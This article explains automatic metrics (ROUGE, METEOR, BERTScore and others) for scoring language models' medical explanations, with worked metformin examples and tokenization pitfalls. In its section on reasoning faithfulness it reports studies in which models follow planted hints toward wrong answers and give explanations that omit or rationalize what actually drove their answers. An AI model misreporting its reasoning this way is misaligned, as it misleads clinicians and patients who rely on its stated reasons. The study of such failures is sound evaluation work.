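# Judging medical explanations by language models: ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore, BARTScore and AlignScore as tests of factual faithfulness

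## Medical explanations and the texts they are checked against

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Patients, students and clinicians ask these models to explain medical matters, such as why one option in an exam question is right, why a hospital doctor stopped a drug, or what a trial result means for someone with the disease. A generated medical explanation gives reasons for an answer or decision, or puts a finding into terms its reader can use. It usually mixes facts about one patient or study with general medical knowledge.

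Medical explanations need to be checked for accuracy, but few doctors have time to read thousands of them. Evaluators therefore often use automatic metrics, programs that compare each explanation with another text and return a number. ROUGE and METEOR count shared words. BERTScore and BARTScore use trained language models to measure similarity and likelihood, respectively, and AlignScore estimates whether a source text supports each sentence of the explanation. Developers built all five for general tasks such as summarization and translation, not specifically for medicine.

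Exam questions provide the clearest example of explanations that evaluators can score. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,524 difficult real cases from the Clinical Challenge series of the JAMA medical journals and 308 exam-style questions from the study platform Medbullets. Each comes with an expert's explanation of why the right option is better than the others, averaging about 630 words for the journal cases and 410 for the exam questions. To test explaining separately from answering, the researchers gave language models the case and the correct answer and asked only for the reasons.

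### Why fluency is a risk

Readers without medical training tend to take a well-written explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia University's biomedical informatics department describes a study in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026) in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that gave its reasons in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady, although those who saw the tool's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more.

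Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 members of the public answers to real patients' questions. The participants rated AI answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and they could tell the two apart only about half the time. The model was an older one, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems, but readers still seem to have trouble judging answers from newer models. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ten laypeople and five physicians rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' ratings of accuracy and potential harm differed between the three models, but the laypeople scored all three about equally well.

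Clinicians are better protected against errors, but not fully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with unaltered ChatGPT advice and 73.3% when the investigators had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

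Explanations can also help a reader catch mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment with 101 radiologists, in which step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI support. Radiologists shown wrong step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, while those shown a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4's own diagnoses, which were right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). Still, radiologists seem to use the stated reasons, so it is worth checking them as well as the final answer.

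### Candidate, reference and source

The explanation under test is the candidate. A reference is an explanation of the same matter by an expert, which serves as a model answer. The source is the text on which the explanation should rest, such as a patient's notes, a case description or the abstract of a trial. A small invented case makes the difference concrete:

- Source: "eGFR fell from 48 to 24. Metformin discontinued."
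- Reference: "Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen."
- Paraphrase: "The drug was discontinued since renal function had worsened."
- Reversal: "Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen."
- True addition: "Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen, which raises the risk of lactic acidosis."

Estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Laboratories usually calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Healthy young adults have values of around 90 or more, and a value of 24 means severely reduced kidney function. Metformin, a diabetes drug, leaves the body through the kidneys. When they filter too little, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and dangerous excess of lactic acid in the blood. The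 US label rules out metformin for patients with an eGFR below 30.

Comparing a candidate with the reference tests whether it resembles what an expert wrote, while comparing it with the source tests whether the record supports it. A candidate can pass either test and fail the other. "Metformin was discontinued after eGFR fell to 24" stays very close to the source but shares only two words with the reference. The reversal shares seven of its eight words with the reference but contradicts the source. The paraphrase shares only three of its nine words with the reference, although any doctor would accept it.

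Even the reference goes a little beyond the source. The notes list two events without stating that one caused the other, and the expert added the "because" from medical knowledge. A strict checker could mark that word as unsupported. Exam explanations go much further beyond their source. One expert explanation in the Medbullets set includes the statement that joint pain or arthritis is often the most common first symptom of lupus, an autoimmune disease. This is general textbook knowledge, and a case description records only one patient.

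Either text can also be flawed. In their review of work on clinical summaries, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out that reference-based metrics are only as good as their references, and that health records can contain conflicting or incorrect information. A bad reference lowers the scores of good explanations, and a mistake in the record raises the scores of explanations that repeat it.

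### Three properties of an explanation

A candidate is faithful, or factually consistent, if its statements agree with the source. It is factually correct if its statements agree with medical knowledge, whether or not the source contains them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation (2022)* makes the same distinction, and notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two properties indistinguishable. *FaithBench (2024)*, a test set for summaries, illustrates why they should be kept separate. If a passage states that water has a smell, the sentence "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. The opposite case matters more in medicine. If a leaflet wrongly states that metformin is safe at any level of kidney function, a candidate that repeats the claim is faithful but factually incorrect.

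Researchers often call both kinds of failure hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization (2026)*, on clinical notes, separates intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds information the source lacks. The reversal is intrinsic. The true addition is extrinsic, even though it is medically sound and a patient might well want to know it. *CuraView (2026)*, a system for checking discharge summaries, checks only for contradictions of the patient's record, because a program can look those up. Factual correctness cannot always be checked this way because, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination (2025)* observes, models in healthcare must often rely on implicit knowledge of the field, with no single authoritative source to check against.

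Support in a source is nevertheless some evidence of correctness. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Its answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians reading them judged that at least one citation supported the answer, and 65.8% otherwise. When the assistant was wrong and a physician had started out right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The counts are small, but the difference is large and suggests that a wrong explanation is more persuasive when a citation seems to support it.

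The third property is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models (2025)* uses the term reasoning faithfulness for it, which invites confusion with faithfulness to a source. The two need different tests. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the match between a model's reasons and its behaviour on 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Each question described a patient. A helper model listed the concepts in the description, such as vital signs or symptoms, and rewrote the question with one concept removed at a time. The researchers collected 50 responses per question and computed two quantities for every concept:

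- its causal effect, meaning how far the model's distribution of answers shifted when the concept disappeared;
- its explanation-implied effect, meaning how often the model's explanations presented the concept as an influence on the answer.

The score is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between how often a model names a concept and how much that concept affects its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals are wide because there were so few questions, so the order of the three models means little. The upper limits do show that none came close to a perfect match.

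One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Removing her mental status on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (effect 0.32), yet Claude never mentioned her mental status in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less. Both facts are in the case description, so checking the explanations against it would reveal nothing wrong with citing them.

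Later experiments on newer models support the same conclusion. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the passage behind each reasoning step in 100 MedQA questions, then blanked out the passages one at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed cited concepts from 150 questions for six models and found that 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalize afterwards. Another possible explanation is that an easy case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. The results of a second test by Afolabi and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They added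 a hint that named a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in about half of the cases.

None of the five metrics measures this third property. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models (2026)* explains that checking a text can verify what it states, but finding out why a model gave its answer requires an intervention, such as changing the input and watching the output. Suppose one model writes the reference sentence because it used the eGFR values, and another writes it because the user had hinted at the kidneys. Every metric gives both the same score because the words are identical.

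### Concepts behind the numbers

Suppose a candidate contains four statements, three of which also appear in a reference that contains six. Precision is the share of the candidate's statements that appear in the reference, 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that appear in the candidate, 3/6 = 0.50. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.60, and is high only when precision and recall are both high. ROUGE applies the same arithmetic to words and word sequences.

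An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or a text. Items used in similar ways get similar lists. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, "stopped" might be (0.9, 0.2), "discontinued" (0.8, 0.3) and "kidney" (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists, is 0.99 for "stopped" and "discontinued" and 0.32 for "stopped" and "kidney". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Opposites such as "stopped" and "started" can also have similar embeddings because they occur in much the same sentences, so cosine similarity may not reveal that an explanation has replaced one with the other.

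One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "eGFR fell from 48 to 24" entails "eGFR fell", contradicts "eGFR rose", and leaves open whether the patient has diabetes.

Researchers usually test a metric by reporting a correlation coefficient between its scores and expert ratings. The usual coefficients all run from −1 to 1, but they can differ on the same data. For example, experts might rate four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a metric scores them 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.30. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line, and here it is 0.47 because the 0.90 is far off the line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, and it is 0.80 because the metric swapped only the top two explanations. Kendall's coefficient compares the order of each pair. The metric ordered five of the six possible pairs as the experts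 did and one the other way, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check first which coefficient each one used.

When experts give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating, researchers often use the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For every possible cut-off score, the curve plots the share of faithful explanations that pass against the share of unfaithful ones that pass. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen faithful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. If two faithful explanations score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the faithful one scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the area is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

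### The five metrics side by side

| Metric | What it compares | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words or word sequences in candidate and reference | A reference | Precision, recall and F1, each from 0 to 1 |
| METEOR | Single words, including word stems and synonyms, and their order | A reference, a stemmer and a synonym list | One score from 0 to 1 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of the words in candidate and reference | A reference and a language model such as BERT | Precision, recall and F1, usually between 0 and 1 |
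| BARTScore | How probable one text is, given the other | A reference or a source, and the language model BART | An average log-probability, at most 0; closer to 0 is better |
| AlignScore | Each candidate sentence and passages of the source | A source and a model trained to judge support | One score from 0 to 1 |

An evaluator can run ROUGE or BERTScore with the source in place of the reference. The score then measures closeness to the source notes, and a published table that reports only "ROUGE" may leave the reader unsure which comparison was made. Scores from different metrics also can't be compared directly. A BARTScore of −2 and a BERTScore of 0.9 may describe the same sentence. Even equal scores can mean different things, since a BERTScore of 0.9 indicates similar wording or meaning, while an AlignScore of 0.9 is a model's estimate that the source supports the text.

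## Measuring word overlap with ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE and METEOR give a candidate credit for using the same words as the reference. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for scoring automatic summaries, and Banerjee and Lavie proposed METEOR in 2005 for machine translation. Medical researchers later adopted both. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systems that write radiology reports. At least six of the studies reported both scores, usually beside a measure of clinical findings.

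### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The general name for a run of n neighbouring words is an n-gram, so the two are cases of ROUGE-N:

- recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference
- precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the candidate
- F1 = 2 × shared n-grams / (n-grams in the candidate + n-grams in the reference)

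The last line is the usual F1 formula, simplified. A repeated word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate text doesn't score higher just because it repeats "kidney" ten times.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the reference and the candidate, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the reference has m words and the candidate has n words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n and F1 is 2L/(m + n). *CardioLens* (2026), a benchmark for reports on heart MRI scans, scores them with ROUGE-L.

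The reference in the metformin example, "Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen", has eight words and seven word pairs. Without punctuation and capitals, the three candidates score as follows:

| | Reversal | True addition | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the candidate | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Words shared | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
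| ROUGE-1 recall | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 14/16 = 0.875 | 16/23 = 0.70 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 14/21 = 0.67 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The only candidate that contradicts the patient's notes has the highest F1 score on all three measures. Its lead over the true addition is smaller on ROUGE-2, because changing "stopped" to "started" breaks two word pairs, "was stopped" and "stopped because". ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 here because the shared words occur in the same order in every candidate.

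Even the paraphrase's score of 0.35 comes mostly from non-medical words. The words it shares with the reference are "was", "function" and "had". Removing "the", "was", "since", "because" and "had" leaves five words in each text, with only "function" in common, and lowers the score to 0.20.

### How METEOR matches words

METEOR first pairs words of the candidate with words of the reference, each word at most once. In the default version that Banerjee and Lavie describe, this happens in three stages, and each stage handles only the words still unpaired:

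1. Identical words pair up.
2. Words with the same stem pair up. A program called the Porter stemmer cuts off endings, so "computers" matches "computer".
3. Synonyms pair up. Two words count as synonyms if they share at least one meaning in WordNet, a general dictionary database that groups English words by meaning.

If a stage allows several equally large sets of pairs, METEOR takes the one whose connecting lines would cross least often if the two texts stood one above the other. It then calculates precision P and recall R from the paired words and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

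Fmean = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)

Finally, METEOR penalizes scattered matches. It groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts.

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

The reversal has seven paired words in two chunks, "Metformin was" and "because kidney function had fallen". The true addition repeats the whole reference as one chunk.

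| | Reversal | True addition | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired words | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Chunks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fmean | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.370 |
| Penalty | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.148 |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The paraphrase's score depends on whether the software matches "discontinue" with "stop", which WordNet lists as synonyms. With that fourth pair, P is 4/9, R is 4/8, Fmean is 0.494, the penalty is 0.063 and the score is 0.46. Krishna's code for the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a free Python library, stems the unmatched words before checking for synonyms (*Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*). Stemming turns "discontinued" into "discontinu", which is not in WordNet, so the match fails and the score stays at 0.32.

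### Why METEOR puts the true addition first

ROUGE-1 F1 scores the reversal above the true addition, while METEOR does the opposite, almost entirely because it gives more weight to recall. The true addition contains every word of the reference, so its recall is perfect, and its seven extra words lower its METEOR score only slightly. If a candidate repeats the eight-word reference and adds k words that match nothing, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 16/(16 + k) and its METEOR Fmean is 80/(80 + k). Such a candidate scores below the reversal once it has three extra words on ROUGE-1, or 13 on METEOR.

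METEOR's ranking here is right by luck, because neither formula accounts for whether the extra words are true. "Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen, which is always a sign of cancer" also adds seven words to the reference. The addition is false and would frighten a patient, but the sentence gets the same scores as the sound explanation, 0.70 on ROUGE-1 and 0.92 on METEOR.

Banerjee and Lavie had good reason to favour recall. In their comparison of Chinese-to-English translation systems, recall alone had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of the systems, against 0.75 for precision. But translators have little reason to add to the source text, whereas someone explaining a treatment often adds general medical knowledge. METEOR gives precision so little weight that these additions barely affect the score.

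### Settings that change the result

Lin designed ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) around recall. Most software now returns precision, recall and F1 together, and authors choose which to report. This choice can reverse a ranking. The true addition scores higher than the reversal on ROUGE-1 recall (1.00 versus 0.875) but lower on F1.

*CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for text about scientific papers, reports that changing only the ROUGE package raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about three points out of 100. One package stemmed words by default. The other, from the AI company Hugging Face, did not, and still doesn't. Readers could easily mistake a gain of that size for an improvement in the model.

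**Tokenization.** Before counting, software splits a text into units called tokens, which can remove symbols that matter in medical writing. By default, TorchMetrics replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, according to its *ROUGE Score* documentation. "Give 0.5 mg daily" then becomes "give 0 5 mg daily", and "Give 5.0 mg daily" becomes "give 5 0 mg daily". The tokens are the same, so a tenfold overdose gets a perfect ROUGE-1 of 1.00, while ROUGE-L falls to 0.80 because the order differs. "eGFR < 30" and "eGFR > 30" become identical on every ROUGE score, as do "HER2+" and "HER2−", which describe breast cancers that need different drugs. TorchMetrics lets users supply their own cleaning function, and text with doses or laboratory values needs one that keeps decimal points and signs.

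The Hugging Face wrapper for METEOR calls the NLTK code. With recent NLTK versions, it first splits off punctuation marks as separate tokens, so full stops count as matching words. In the metformin example, this tokenization changes the scores to 0.88 for the reversal, 0.91 for the true addition and 0.35 for the paraphrase, which halves the gap between the first two.

Google Research's *rouge-score 0.1.2* offers two versions of ROUGE-L. The plain version treats the whole text as one sequence, while "rougeLsum" compares sentence by sentence and expects each sentence on its own line. If the reference is "eGFR fell. Metformin was stopped." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse order, the plain version gives 3/5 = 0.60 and rougeLsum gives 1.00. Explanations of several hundred words can present the same reasons in many orders, so the choice of version matters more for them than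 for one-line summaries.

When there are several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each one and keeps the best score, and TorchMetrics does the same for ROUGE by default. If a second expert had written "The drug was stopped since renal function had worsened", the paraphrase would share eight of nine words with it, and its ROUGE-1 would rise from 0.35 to 0.89. More references therefore help the metrics recognize rewording, but they don't help them detect reversals, because "The drug was started since renal function had worsened" would also score 0.89.

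When explanations are scored against a single reference, the ranking of models may depend on who wrote that reference. *References Matter* (2025), a study of general summaries, found that rankings by ROUGE and similar scores depended strongly on the choice of reference. Changing the reference often moved scores more than changing from one leading model to another. No comparable result exists for medical explanations, but experts have at least as much freedom in explaining a diagnosis as in summarizing a news story.

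ROUGE and METEOR scores can depend on the software used to compute them. *Meh-Tricks*, a student replication project at the University of Göttingen, summarizes Max Grusky's 2023 survey of more than 2,000 papers. The survey found that papers routinely omitted the settings needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores, and that thousands relied on packages with defects that produced wrong values. METEOR has similar problems. NLTK's defaults reproduce the 2005 formula, but its code pairs repeated words by working backwards through both texts and never counts crossings, although its comments describe the original rule. This can change the number of chunks in a long explanation. The later Java program, *Meteor 1.5*, has its own options for lowercasing and normalizing text. It can also print precision, recall and fragmentation separately, which is more useful than the single score for checking whether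 a candidate omitted or added something.

METEOR takes its synonyms from WordNet, which covers everyday English far better than clinical language. WordNet does not treat "renal" and "kidney" as synonyms, because one is an adjective and the other a noun. METEOR also pairs only single words, and Krishna's code discards every multiword WordNet synonym, so "hypertension" cannot match "high blood pressure". False matches also occur, because METEOR accepts a pair if the two words share any meaning. Banerjee and Lavie themselves call this a poor man's method. For example, "stroke" and "shot" are synonyms in tennis, so METEOR can match a patient's stroke with a flu shot.

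### Dangerous edits and harmless rewordings

In medical text, a single word often determines what happens to a patient, but an overlap metric gives it the same weight as any other word. The table shows how much some typical errors lower the scores. The last two sentence pairs come from work on chest X-rays, and the rest are invented. All scores use the formulas above and ignore punctuation.

| Change | Reference | Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR |
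|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error: cause and effect | Dehydration caused the kidney injury | The kidney injury caused dehydration | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Error: negation | There is no evidence of lactic acidosis | There is evidence of lactic acidosis | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Error: side of the body | The stone is in the left kidney | The stone is in the right kidney | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Error: drug name | Hydroxyzine 25 mg was prescribed for itching | Hydralazine 25 mg was prescribed for itching | 0.86 | 0.86 |
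| Error: dose | Restart metformin at 500 mg daily | Restart metformin at 5000 mg daily | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Error: direction of change | Kidney function has improved since March | Kidney function has worsened since March | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Error: certainty | The scan may show early cancer | The scan does show early cancer | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sound: medical term | She had a heart attack | She had a myocardial infarction | 0.60 | 0.59 |
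| Sound: dosing interval | Take one tablet twice daily | Take one tablet every 12 hours | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Sound: plain language | New left retrocardiac opacity | New opacity behind the heart on the left side | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Sound: sign and finding | Blunted costophrenic angle | Trace pleural effusion | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hydroxyzine relieves itching, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Every error in the table scores higher than every accurate rewording, so no cut-off could accept the rewordings and reject the errors.

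The retrocardiac pair comes from *ReEvalMed*, for which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports with clinicians and labelled each change as dangerous or harmless. The dangerous changes include swapping left and right, changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm, and describing fluid in the lungs as "worsened" instead of "improved". On average, ROUGE-L and METEOR both scored the dangerous versions higher than the harmless ones. However, the harmless pairs contained less unchanged text around the edit, which by itself lowers the scores.

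The last pair is from *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), which uses it as an example of equivalent wording that overlap metrics score poorly. The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm on an X-ray, and a little fluid around the lung rounds it off. Scarring can blunt the angle too, so the two wordings may not be strictly equivalent. The models in that study reached a ROUGE-L of only 0.04 to 0.17 on whole reports. Scores this low are hard to interpret because they could come from different wording, wrong findings or both. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical chat systems, also warns that clinically identical statements can have very low ROUGE scores.

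Longer n-grams help with some of the errors. In the cause-and-effect pair, ROUGE-2 falls to 0.50 and ROUGE-L to 0.60. But changing one word can also spoil a causal claim, and "Metformin was stopped although kidney function had fallen" still scores 0.875 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Negation is particularly difficult because, as *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) points out, the "no" may be far from the disease it rules out. In "no sign of fluid, collapse, infection or fracture", "no" applies to the fracture, but no run of four words contains both.

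A factual error lowers ROUGE less in a longer text. A candidate that copied a 410-word explanation, about the average length in the Medbullets set, and changed "stopped" to "started" would have a ROUGE-1 of 409/410, or 0.998. "Pneumothorax is present" scores only 0.29 against "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung), but the same negation error in a full explanation would barely change the score.

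Recall falls noticeably when a candidate leaves out a whole paragraph. The drop depends on how many words are missing, however, so leaving out a four-word warning lowers recall less than leaving out a sentence of pleasantries.

### Uses that remain

The reasons to keep using these scores are mostly practical. *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit for scoring radiology text, notes that overlap metrics are simple to compute and need no medical annotation or trained model. They can score thousands of explanations on an ordinary laptop in seconds. Unlike a model judge, they guarantee the same score every time with the same software and settings, and they let anyone list the matched words to see why a candidate scored as it did.

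Word-overlap scores can also show large differences between versions of a model. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) trained models on records from a German radiation oncology department and scored ten case summaries. Before this training, LLaMA-2 had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.161 and wrote some text unrelated to the patient. Its score rose to 0.352 after training, and the newer LLaMA-3 did better still, so the researchers chose LLaMA-3 for writing full letters. Part of the gain from training probably reflects the model learning the department's house style, which raises its ROUGE score. Hou and colleagues considered ROUGE too limited for medical content, so they had five physicians rate the letters for correctness and completeness.

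The values are only meaningful within one such comparison. Tran and colleagues report that the highest METEOR score, 0.152, went to a system called METransformer. This is far below the metformin paraphrase's 0.32, but the gap is weak evidence of either text's quality, since a full radiology report has many more places to differ from its reference than a single sentence does. A hospital therefore cannot take a rule such as "accept anything above 0.5" from someone else's study.

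Recall is useful for checking coverage. If every explanation of a metformin decision should mention kidney function and lactic acidosis, an evaluator can list those phrases as a short reference and look for candidates with low ROUGE-2 recall. Low recall means the candidate either omitted the point or reworded it, and a person can quickly check which. High recall shows that the words are present, but the candidate might still wrongly say that metformin prevents lactic acidosis.

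Overlap metrics work best on templated text, such as leaflets in which only the drug, the dose and the date vary. A developer can store approved leaflets, regenerate them after each software update and check every one whose ROUGE-L falls below 1.00. Penalizing paraphrase is useful here because any rewording is a fault. The developer should still compare numbers, units and symbols exactly, because the default cleaning step removes symbols such as "<" and ">", so a change from "eGFR < 30" to "eGFR > 30" would still get a perfect score.

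## Measuring learned similarity with BERTScore and BARTScore

The main weakness of word overlap is that a sound rewording can score close to zero. BERTScore and BARTScore address this by using language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so neither needs a synonym list.

### How BERTScore matches words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use contextual embeddings, which depend on the whole sentence. "Stroke" gets different numbers in "a stroke weakened her left arm" and "a tennis stroke", two uses that METEOR's dictionary can confuse. The calculation has four steps:

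1. A tokenizer splits both texts into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.
2. A language model such as BERT turns every token into an embedding.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token, which gives a matrix.
4. For each token, the program keeps only the highest similarity to any token in the other text.

Precision is the average of these highest similarities over the candidate's tokens, and recall is the average over the reference's tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

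The matrix below compares a shortened reference, "Metformin was stopped", with two candidates. The similarities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Candidate | Word | metformin | was | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | metformin | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| | was | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| | started | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | the | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | drug | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
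| | was | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| | discontinued | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

For the reversal, the highest values in the three rows are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93, so precision is 0.96. The highest values in the three columns are the same three numbers, so recall and F1 are also 0.96. The paraphrase has a precision of (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.97 + 0.94)/4 = 0.83, a recall of (0.80 + 0.97 + 0.94)/3 = 0.90 and an F1 of 0.86.

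In this example "discontinued" is slightly closer to "stopped" than "started" is. The reversal still scores higher because its other words match almost perfectly, while "the" and "drug" have only approximate matches in the paraphrase. BERTScore gives the paraphrase a much higher score than ROUGE-1, which would give it 0.29 and the reversal 0.67, but both metrics rank the two candidates in the wrong order.

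Zhang and colleagues call step 4 greedy matching. Several tokens may share one partner, so a candidate that repeats "kidney" ten times can match all ten to a single "kidney" in the reference. ROUGE does not allow this. Zhang and colleagues also tried finding the best overall assignment between the two texts, but it brought no consistent improvement.

Papers differ in which part of BERTScore they report. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for machine translation, but *AgentsEval* (2026), a system for checking medical imaging reports, defines "Bert-Score" as precision alone. A report that omits half of the reference's findings could still score well on this measure if the other half matches.

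### Giving rare words more weight

By default every token counts equally. BERTScore also offers inverse document frequency (idf) weighting, which gives more weight to tokens that occur in few references:

idf(w) = −log(share of references that contain w)

Giving rare words more weight makes sense for captions and news, where they tend to carry the content, but in medicine some of the most important words are common. Suppose that 80 of 100 references contain "no" and five contain "acidosis". Their weights are 0.22 and 3.00 (ignoring a small correction for unseen words), so a poor match for "acidosis" lowers recall about 13 times as much as an equally poor match for "no". If every reference mentioned metformin, the drug's name would have a weight of zero, and naming the wrong drug would barely affect recall.

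The evidence for weighting is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes helped slightly with translation and sometimes made no difference. For image captions, it raised the correlation between recall and human ratings from 0.89 to 0.92. According to the documentation of their software package, *BERTScore*, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. Because the weights are calculated from the references, adding new cases to a test set can also change the scores of old ones.

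### Why raw scores crowd together

A BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by the metric's developers, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. This is probably because the model's embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Keeping only each token's best match raises the average further.

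High raw scores can be misleading. *GEP* (2025), a study of private data leaking from medical chatbots, reports RoBERTa-based F1 scores of 0.841 for ChatGPT and 0.845 for ChatDoctor, a model tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. It also notes that two completely unrelated sentences could get very high scores.

Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from the web, averaged their BERTScores and used the result as a baseline b, the score to expect from texts that have nothing to do with each other:

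rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling sets the baseline score to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. In the package's example, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. If the chatbot scores came from the same model and layer, they would rescale to only about 0.06 and 0.08.

Rescaling multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, here about six. The ranking of explanations and the Pearson and Kendall correlations with expert ratings therefore stay the same. If "started" outscored "discontinued" before, it still does. Cut-offs have to change, though, because a raw score of 0.90 becomes about 0.41. Percentage changes also differ. A drop in the raw score from 0.95 to 0.90 is 5% on the raw scale but about 42% after rescaling, so a paper that reports "BERTScore fell by 5%" has to state which scale it used.

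Random web sentences also give a low baseline for medical text. Two explanations of different kidney cases share vocabulary and style, so they will probably score well above 0.83 even if neither is relevant to the other. An evaluator can get a more useful baseline by scoring each candidate against the reference for a different question. The package accepts custom baseline files.

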